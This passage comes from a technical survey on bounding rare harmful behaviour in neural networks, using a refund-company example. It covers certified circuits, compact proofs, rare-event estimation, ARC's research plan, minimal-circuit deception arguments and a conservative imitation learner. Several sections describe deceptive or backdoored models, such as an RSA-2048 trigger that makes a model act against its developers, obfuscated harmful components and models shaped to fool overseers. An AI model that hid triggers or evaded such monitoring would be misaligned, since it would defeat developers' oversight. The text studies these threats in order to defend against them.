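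In either form, the certificate applies only to which components the algorithm selects and does not limit what any of them does on a new input. For the main image results r is 1, while a real shift might replace all 50 photographs. The language experiments reach r = 59 with 100 example prompts, but they delete each prompt with probability 0.99. A run therefore keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of runs keep none, so the votes hardly depend on the dataset and edits to it have little effect on them.

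Anani and colleagues also measured how well their circuits work on shifted images, which the theorem doesn't cover. They found circuits in ResNet-101, an image classifier, for 100 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and set the rest of the network to zero.

| Image set | Whole model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
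| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's categories) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also 15 to 41 percent smaller than the ordinary ones on the shifted sets. A plain majority vote over the same number of runs did clearly worse, so abstaining on doubtful components contributed to the gain. When the team searched for circuits again on the shifted images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did.

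These accuracies need careful interpretation because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 percent. For each method and image set, they also reported accuracy at the circuit size that performed best. Accuracy on ImageNet-O is hard to interpret at all if its objects belong to none of the model's categories. The gains were much smaller on other models. On a vision transformer, the best accuracies of the two methods differed by at most about 2 points. On GPT-2 Small, certification raised accuracy on shifted prompts from 85 to 91 percent in the hardest of three tasks, and accuracy on the other two was already 99 percent or more.

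The first column of the table is the most informative for judging harmlessness. On ImageNet-A, the whole model is right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits are right 94 percent of the time, so removing the other components must have changed the answer on at least 87 percent of the images. Components the method leaves out of a circuit can therefore have a very large effect on the model's answers for shifted inputs.

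### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers mostly treat a network as a series of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a model works makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

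There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is feasible and proves its exact accuracy. The other proofs rely on how the models work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues also show that a model of this type gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler ones right. These simpler sequences keep the same largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers, all from the original sequence. Only these need to be checked, and there are far fewer of them.

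| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together, at their worst | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the model's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Also avoid the remaining costly steps for those matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 points lower. The guarantees weaken quickly as the proofs get shorter still. The short proofs also depend on a trick for adding two quantities that vary by different amounts. Without it, the 70.2 percent guarantee falls to 34.9 percent. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so a proof can also be used to test the explanation behind it.

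The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation never describes the weights perfectly, and the leftover parts look like noise. A proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 from a refund logit of −6. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically around 1, and the probability of an unchecked refund stays below about 0.7 percent. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10, which gives a probability of 98 percent. In the trained models, approximating each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately gave small errors, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

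The team also tried the method on 604 other models with lists of different lengths, and described how to adapt it to other input distributions and to a measure based on the model's output probabilities. The published figures assume that every list is equally likely, so they are claims about the average. A guarantee of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, and a deployment distribution could consist entirely of those. But the proof also identifies the lists for which the simpler sequences all pass. The model is correct on all of these lists, however often each one occurs, so they form a region in the sense used here.

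### Describing a region of language

A small box around an image contains other images that look the same to a person. But a language model represents each token as a vector, and a small box around that vector typically contains no other token, so a proof for the box covers only one real message. A box wide enough for the whole vocabulary contains mostly vectors that no text produces, and the verifier would have to prove the bound for those too.

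The company could define a region by allowing word substitutions. If each word of a 20-word message has five acceptable versions, the region holds 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, messages, and one proof might cover them all. But the region wouldn't include messages from customers who reorder the sentence, write in Portuguese, or paste in an old transcript. These are the shifts the company is worried about, and none of them is easy to express as ranges of numbers.

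Another option is to state the region in terms of activations. The company records the range of each activation at C's layer on conversations from P, proves the bound for every combination inside those ranges, and monitors live traffic for conversations that leave them. The company doesn't have to describe Portuguese in advance, but it may get too many alarms. If each of 768 activations falls outside its range once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, about 7 percent of checks will raise an alarm even on familiar conversations. Wider ranges would reduce the alarms but also weaken the bound.

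Some components have a bound that holds for every possible text. If normalization gives each activation vector a a length of about 28, a piece of the weights that adds u(v·a) can never add a vector longer than about 28 times the product of the lengths of u and v. If u has length 0.1 and v has length 0.5, the limit is about 1.4. On an input unrelated to v, the piece would typically add a vector of length about 0.05, so the limit is about 28 times larger than the typical contribution. The bound covers only what the piece adds at its own layer, and later layers may amplify it.

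### Whether the proved property is the harm

A verifier needs the harm written as an inequality. The refund company can do this, since an unchecked refund means the model issues a refund command while the record shows no completed check. A manipulative reply has no comparable formula because it can be worded in countless ways.

Even with a numerical output, which components look dispensable depends on the measure chosen. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits on the same regions of digit images under three requirements. The circuits averaged 12 neurons when the winning digit had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 16 when the correct digit's logit had to stay within 2 of the original, and 28 when no digit's logit could move by more than 4.

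The tolerances are also wide. An increase of 2 in the refund logit, from −6 to −4, raises the probability from 0.25 to 1.8 percent, which is already above the company's threshold. An increase of 5, the tolerance used for traffic signs, would raise the probability to 26.9 percent.

Limits on single steps also add up over a reply, as they do over long sessions. To keep C's effect within 1 percentage point over 500 tokens, the company would have to prove that C never shifts the next-token distribution by more than 0.002 percentage points in total variation distance, whatever came before.

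### How large a model these proofs can cover

| Method | What the proof covers | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Agreement between circuit and model on every image very close to a few chosen ones | Traffic-sign classifier, about 273,000 parameters |
| Gross and colleagues | Average accuracy over all lists of four numbers | One-layer transformer, 8,320 parameters |
| Anani and colleagues | A component's majority vote after a limited number of dataset edits | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters |

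The first two parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. Only one method in the table is applied to a general-purpose language model, and it is the one that does not bound a component's influence.

Exact verification of networks built from rectified linear units is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. The CIFAR-10 circuits took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, the 10,000 components of the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would take nearly five days, but each query on a network of that size would be far harder. A query about C alone avoids the search through components, but the query itself is still hard.

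Methods that use little compute lose precision as models get deeper. If each layer can double the width of the intervals, 30 layers can widen them by a factor of about a billion. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, and verifiers have been improving quickly. Gross and colleagues doubt that this kind of imprecision can always be fixed. They suspect that in many cases where small errors clearly don't build up across layers, there is no short explanation for why.

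They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. For the 100 leftover terms above, that would mean assuming a total of about 1 instead of 10. The company would get a useful number for a much larger model, but it would lose protection against inputs where the errors all point the same way, including when someone has deliberately obfuscated the weights to produce such an input.

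## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

By the rule of three, the refund company would need 3 billion clean test conversations to show that component C exceeds its threshold in at most one conversation in a billion. Proofs that could rule out the failure altogether work only for much smaller models. Low probability estimation methods attempt to estimate rates this low from far fewer runs. Some search for inputs that cause the failure, and others estimate its frequency from the model's activations or weights.

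A failure this rare can still matter, because a service with a billion conversations a year should expect it about once a year, and a shift can make it far more common. If the company knew that P(E) was at most one in a billion, the upper limit after even the 50,000-fold rise in conversations with case numbers would be 0.005 percent, rather than a useless 150 percent.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that a language model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution. If that probability is far below 1/n, n random samples will almost always contain no case, and finding none can't distinguish a probability of one in 10^10 from one in 10^20.

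Wu and Hilton also suggest using such estimates against deceptive alignment. A developer would build an input distribution that gives some probability, however small, to any input that might appear in deployment, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

C's influence is more complicated to estimate than how often a model produces a certain output, because it depends on the model's output both with and without C. The company could treat the two runs as one larger model whose output is the difference, but the experiments below address only the simpler problem.

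### Searching for inputs that cause the failure

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution where the failure is common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Averaging these values over all sampled inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the original distribution, provided the new one can produce every failing input.

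Suppose one conversation in a million contains a case number, and C exceeds its threshold in 40 percent of those. Engineers draw 1,000 conversations, half of them with case numbers. Case numbers are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in P, so each failure counts as 1/500,000. About 200 failures give an estimate of 200/500,000/1,000, or 4 in 10 million, which is the true rate. Random sampling would need an average of 2.5 million conversations to find one failure.

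The engineers in this example already know the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, Wu and Hilton search for it using gradients, which estimate how much replacing each token would raise the logit of the target output. Their simpler method treats every position in the text separately. It makes tokens more probable if they tend to raise the target logit, draws new samples, measures the effects again and repeats. This method misses triggers that depend on a combination of tokens, such as when a model produces the target only if the last two tokens are the same.

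Their other method walks from one complete input to the next, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to choose candidate replacements, and an acceptance rule makes the walk visit an input more often if the input is likely under the original distribution and gives the target a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the method from a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

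Both methods return zero if they never find a failing input, and sometimes finding one is infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input, and one particular hash counts as a failure. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces that hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of failure by treating the hash as random, which gives one in 2^256.

### Extrapolating from activations

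Wu and Hilton's main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need an example of the failure. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs, and record the activations from which it computes its final logits.
2. Find the direction that leads most directly from typical activations to ones that produce the target token.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b, so that a and b are uncorrelated.
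4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate what share of the n² combinations would produce the target token.

Pairing every value of a with every value of b from 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a failure occurs when both a and b are unusually high. If each is high in 10 of 10,000 runs, but never in the same run, then 100 of the 100 million combinations fail, and the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

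This is correct only if a and b are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is −2 when a is 0 and 1 otherwise. Then a and b are uncorrelated, even though a completely determines b. Treating them as independent gives a probability of one in nine to the combination a = 1, b = −2, which never happens. If C's trigger raises a and b together, multiplying their separate probabilities can make the failure look far rarer than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating its probability.

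Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three transformers with one, two and four layers. They built inputs of 21 to 34 tokens by drawing each token independently from one of eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish text. They counted it as a "failure" when the model gave a particular token the highest logit. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each source and model, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would almost never find one of these tokens.

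Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD. A cruder extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, barely beat guessing the same number every time. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

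Extrapolation is still of interest because developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. Extrapolation might also reduce failures that no search can find.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A third approach estimates the probability of a rare event using a series of increasingly strict thresholds. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine thresholds, then one in a billion passes them all. Estimating all nine fractions takes far fewer samples than estimating the final probability directly.

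Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to a language model's activations:

1. Record the final activations on ordinary inputs and fit a distribution to them.
2. Draw a population of artificial activations from that distribution. Score each by subtracting the highest other logit from the target token's logit, so that the failure happens when the score reaches zero.
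3. Set a threshold that part of the population passes, and record the share. Discard the rest and copy the survivors.
4. Move the copies in small random steps that favour activations typical of ordinary inputs, and reject any step that takes a score below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. Multiply the recorded shares.

The method replaces QLD's independence assumption with a fitted distribution, but that distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this but argue that their version at least makes the assumption explicit and easy to replace. The choice of distribution matters a lot. They use Student's t, which gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. In their tuning runs, the error was typically about five times higher with a bell curve. The search may also reach activations that no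 text could produce.

### How much an underestimate costs

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's tests on the same three models and found that the best method depends on how one penalizes errors. Wu and Hilton's penalty is R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors by a factor of 1,000, it is 992 for an underestimate and 5.9 for an overestimate.

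Wu and Hilton's scoring would give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's penalty is finite at zero without this adjustment, and it has a setting that controls how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

| Method | Usual error on the rarest tokens | Where it did well |
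|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often returns zero | Wu and Hilton's tests, after the adjustment |
| QLD | Estimates too high | When underestimates cost much more |
| Splitting | Centred near the truth, but with large errors both ways | When both errors cost about the same |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD beat splitting, because QLD's estimates tend to be too high and so rarely incur the heavy penalty.

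When deciding whether to accept a component as harmless, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. This favours QLD, which tended to overestimate in the three small models tested, though its estimates are not upper limits. The size of the errors also varied widely from token to token, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the method and setting. With the largest spread, an estimate of one in a billion is compatible with a true probability of one in a million. Even the reference figures are rough for events this rare, since 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

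Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could simply block a single dangerous token, and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. They suggest using another model to define such a failure, for example by whether GPT-4 answers yes when asked if a piece of code contains bugs.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare full-length outputs in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many replies at once and regularly shift effort towards the unfinished replies most likely to end in the failure. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal representations, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than random sampling on both small and modern large models.

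The ideal guide for such a search would be the probability that an unfinished reply ends in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the number the researcher wants, so computing the ideal guide requires solving the original problem. The paper also searches for rare replies to a fixed input, so the refund company would still have to average over its customers' messages, including those that activate C.

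### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate a model's behaviour without relying on samples of it. Its approach is based on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The conjecture is that, for any network architecture, some algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. The algorithm receives the weights and an explanation of their structure. This explanation may be about as long as the weights and needn't make sense to a human.

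The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the working rule is that the algorithm must never assume unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose an algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for the average output, then runs 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate it as 100/2^n, because it has checked only 100 inputs and has no structural reason to treat the others as similar. By this rule, the refund company's 100,000 clean tests are no evidence about its other conversations until someone explains why C stayed quiet.

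A good explanation of a model can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities takes about 3 million samples, while finding one catastrophe by chance would take about 10^18. An explanation could give the right estimate just by including the final answer, so ARC requires accurate estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same model.

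ARC's plan for using the principle appears in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher who stresses that he does not speak for the whole organization. It has four stages:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that the estimation algorithm can use.
3. Combine the explanation with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
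4. Train the model to lower this estimate.

The researcher warns against examining a model one neuron at a time, because deception could arise from how neurons interact even though no single neuron can be deceptive. He argues that a safe analysis needs parts that are both simple and unable to "conspire". Many of ARC's algorithms therefore write an estimate as a sum of terms, with no reason to think the terms are correlated. This matters for C because some pairs of components cancel each other or back each other up.

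### The result for random networks

ARC's main published success concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a network with randomly chosen weights, over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running any input through it.

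The algorithm tracks how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the neuron outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a full network, the algorithm also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. These summary numbers are called cumulants. In wide networks, tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

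Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the number of layers is fixed and the accuracy is high enough. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used standard rectified linear units. At a width of 256 and with the same computation, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

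The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the network's final neurons with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30 percent for probabilities near 2 in a million, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. Random sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695.

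But the refund company needs to assess learned components, which random networks don't have. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training changes the weights.

### What the plan still needs

ARC's researcher lists five ingredients for the plan and acknowledges gaps. The plan needs estimators for many more architectures. Even for random perceptrons, Wu and colleagues don't know whether an algorithm can match sampling when the network is very deep or narrow. ARC has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

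The gap is wider for the tools that would find structure during training and turn it into an explanation. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the researcher writes that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, or on a mathematical definition of the behaviour to train for, which he considers the most neglected part. He lists anomaly detection as optional, and work on it is mostly on hold.

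### When the correlations come from customers

Suppose C causes harm only when a conversation is in Portuguese, quotes a case number and includes a pasted transcript, and that each of these features appears in one conversation in 1,000. If the features are independent, all three occur together in one conversation in a billion. But if they appear only in conversations from one travel agency that always writes this way, they occur together in one in 1,000. Even someone who understood the weights perfectly couldn't tell which figure is right, because it depends on who the customers are and how they write.

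ARC's researcher replies that developers can treat the model and its inputs differently. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the customers that way, apart from deliberate tampering with data. Developers can therefore learn about inputs from samples and keep the stricter analysis for the model. In the example, a few thousand logged conversations would probably reveal the agency. But if each feature appeared in only one conversation in a million, the company's 100,000 tests would probably contain none of the features, and the company would have to guess how the features combine.

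He also hopes that the estimate can use whatever the model has learned. Any fact the model learns in training would also go into the explanation, so the estimate would account for a harmful plan that relied on that fact. This is more convincing for a learned optimizer that calculates its chances than for a simple trigger like C, which can respond to case numbers even if nothing in the model represents how often customers quote them.

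The company could also use the estimate only as a training signal, without needing it to be a realistic probability. ARC describes a loop in which one process searches for input distributions with a high probability of catastrophe, while training lowers that probability. The search still has to produce distributions that include the trigger, which may be hard if nobody suspects the trigger exists. And if the estimate is flawed, training may lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

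### Whether the estimates can work on real models

The evidence so far falls far short of the goal. Researchers have tested QLD and splitting only on small models with artificial text, and ARC's clearest success is on untrained networks.

A realistic question would be how often a customer-service agent threatens the customer after 40 messages and several web searches. A huge number of unlikely sequences of events, with different causes, could lead to a threat, and some depend on what the searches return. It is hard to see how any explanation of the weights could cover them all.

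ARC is convinced that very surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. On this view, if something happens often even though a simple estimate puts its probability near zero, there is an explanation that would correct the estimate. The 2025 version of the principle adds that an algorithm monitoring training can find a good enough explanation in time proportional to the training time. ARC has proved neither claim. The second matters more in practice, because developers can't use an explanation that nobody can find.

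### A trigger that no distribution contains

Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then acts against its developers. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the developers can't produce them for a test. Hubinger and colleagues used the factors of a number this size as an example of a clue that training could not contain.

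A developer could follow Wu and Hilton's suggestion to build a very wide input distribution, including messages that contain randomly chosen primes of the right size. There are roughly 10^305 such primes, so the correct ones would come up about once in 10^305 messages. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then be around 10^−305. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and training to lower it would have almost no effect on the model's plan. Yet the probability in deployment could approach 1 once someone publishes the factors.

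A good explanation might still reveal the check. The developer could then ask how the model would behave if the check succeeded, and the estimated probability of catastrophe would be high. But the developer would need to know which check to ask about. A large model may have a vast number of internal conditions, including many that no possible input could meet, and ARC's five ingredients don't include a rule for choosing among them.

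### Weights that hide what they do

Most cryptographers believe in the possibility of indistinguishability obfuscation, which means rewriting any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs to anyone with realistic computing power. A neural network is a program, so someone could in principle hide a harmful component in its weights this way. Even a very good estimation algorithm would then have no hope of finding the component by analysing the finished model.

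ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms, while it is still visible. ARC's researcher considers such monitoring necessary for any probe that must withstand a model working against it. If building the explanation takes as much computation as training the model, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

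The protection this gives depends on who holds the record. In ARC's formulation, the estimation algorithm doesn't need to be able to verify its explanation. A developer that monitored its own training may have good reason to trust the result, but a company that buys or downloads a finished model must rely on whoever trained it to provide an accurate record.

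## Limiting a component's influence without finding it

Two approaches would limit a harmful component's influence even if nobody could find the component in the weights. One selects a type of model that should be unable to contain learned optimizers, and the other lets a system act only where several models agree.

### The smallest circuit that solves a task

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. In *Open question*, Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, would not be a daemon (a learned optimizer). A daemon that predicts well to survive has to work out whether predicting well still serves its goals. During training the answer is always yes, so a circuit with that answer built in would make the same predictions with fewer gates, and it could never decide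 to stop predicting well.

Christiano had no proof. The natural approach would be to show how to turn any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same job. But the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation, even cryptographically, that no efficient procedure can separate them. He also saw the question mainly as practice for more important ones, because nearly all realistic training strongly favours simple models, not just fast ones. A neural network of fixed size does about the same amount of computation on every input, so ordinary training does little to reduce the number of gates.

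Even a proof would cover only learned optimizers. Recognizing an order number takes fewer gates than inspecting the order's record, so a search for small circuits might well select that proxy if it works on P.

### Two counterexamples

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a counterexample that depends on distribution shift. Suppose we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent searches for a strategy whose best response is as easy as possible to exploit. In poker, it might fold whenever we bet heavily, so we learn to win by bluffing. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves has to contain the same search. In the later games, the circuit still predicts a fold, but the opponent calls and we lose.

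The opponent, not the preference for small circuits, causes this problem. But a company can't choose its customers, and it would face the same problem if fraudsters behaved well while it collected training data.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a counterexample that does not require an opponent. Some tasks, such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples, come with their own training data. For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit might store the answers. The stored answers take more space with each new task, but a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the smallest circuit should contain a learning algorithm. That algorithm trains a new model for each task, and nothing requires the new model to be small. If the fastest way of finding a model produces a deceptive one on even a single task, the smallest circuit for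 the whole collection will run that deceptive model.

The conclusion is conditional. One commenter pointed out that a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on one of them exists if and only if a single task with a deceptive smallest circuit exists, so Hubinger had shown that two open problems are equivalent. His case that such circuits exist depends on the story about learning algorithms.

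Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that story. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the solution down, but the smallest circuit could contain the solution directly and omit the search as unnecessary. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that a general search procedure seems hard to beat. Shah agreed that a table of answers would fail there, but still expected good shortcuts to beat general learning.

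One possible repair, based on Hubinger's argument, is to reward the circuit for limiting its own search to small circuits. He left open what objective would do that.

### Why simplicity and speed don't settle it

Demski considers the wider family of such proposals in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. The first is to prefer models with short descriptions. A harmful optimizer should take longer to describe than an honest predictor, because the predictor only has to describe the world, while the optimizer also needs goals, a planning method and a way to tell when to cause harm.

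Demski gives two reasons for doubt. First, if the world contains people with goals and plans, a good predictor has to describe goals and planning anyway, and an optimizer can reuse that description. Second, a short piece of inserted code might turn any honest model into a harmful one. Suppose the honest model takes a billion bits to describe and the insertion takes 1,000. A harmful model that describes everything else 0.0001 percent more compactly is as short as the honest one.

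The second idea is to prefer fast models, on the theory that scheming takes time and that the fastest method is to look up the answer. But a lookup table covering 100 yes-or-no inputs needs about 10^30 entries. Much of artificial intelligence consists of methods that avoid such exponential growth in size, so a preference for small circuits should favour sophisticated algorithms over tables.

Levin complexity combines the two ideas by adding the logarithm of a model's running time to the length of its description, so doubling the time adds one bit. A developer could penalize time more heavily to rule out long computations. Demski objects that the human brain applies roughly the same maximum processing power to every output, so a penalty that still permits this can't exclude human-like intelligence. A harmful model could also spread a long computation over many outputs. If cracking a password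 takes 10 trillion steps, a traffic-control system that produces 10 million outputs needs only a million extra steps for each.

Some researchers argue that time limits make things worse, because they favor models that plan how to use their time. Demski thinks nobody has enough information to judge. He claims only that no known argument rules out harmful optimizers in simple or fast models, not that such models usually contain them.

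### An imitator that asks for help

The second approach tolerates harmful models and restricts what they can do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Given everything that has happened so far, each model assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. To stop a single model from gaining control by predicting well, it also requires agreement:

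1. Rank the models by their current weight.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. With α = 0.05 and weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, the imitator keeps the first three.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose, and learn from the answer.

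Suppose the refund company uses such an imitator to copy an experienced human agent, who offers customers either a replacement or a refund.

| | Replacement | Refund | Ask the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Model 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | |
| **Imitator** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model 3 after turning harmful | 0.05 | 0.95 | |
| **Imitator with harmful model 3** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

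Model 3 now gives a refund a 95 percent probability, but the imitator still offers one on its own only 10 percent of the time. A harmful model can block the imitator, but it can't steer it towards an action to which another kept model gives a low probability. If the agent answers the request by offering a replacement, model 3's weight also falls by a factor of 18 relative to model 1's.

Blocking has a small effect on what happens. Suppose model 1 is exactly right about the agent. Before model 3 turned harmful, the total probability of a refund, counting the agent's own choices, was 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 11 percent. Afterwards it is 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 18.5 percent. As long as the imitator keeps the right model, it takes any action on its own with at most the agent's probability, and requests to the agent can add at most that much again. The total probability of any action is therefore at most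 double the agent's, so if the agent never grants a refund without checking the order, the imitator never does either.

### What the theorem guarantees

A doubling at every step adds up. Over 20 decisions, the probability of a particular bad sequence could grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The imitator therefore needs requests to become rare, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. If we add up the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over unlimited time, the expected total is at most

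s = A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

A finite total means the probability of asking tends to zero, although the requests may never stop entirely. The imitator keeps the true model at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far smaller than w.

The main theorem concerns a bad event within the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator makes every decision, and let z = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the kept set throughout is at most

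t²s / [ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3))]³.

This limit approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. The theorem assumes that the list contains the true model. It also assumes fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action. This assumption would fail if customers tried harder to trick a machine than to trick a person.

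The theorem doesn't require a fixed deployment distribution, because it compares two ways of acting in the same environment, which can change over time and respond to everything the imitator does. The company therefore doesn't have to estimate a distance between P and Q. If customers start writing in Portuguese and the kept models give different predictions of what the agent would do, the imitator queries her and learns from her answers. But the company has to keep her available indefinitely, and the guarantee is limited by her judgement, so if she would handle Portuguese complaints badly, the imitator may too.

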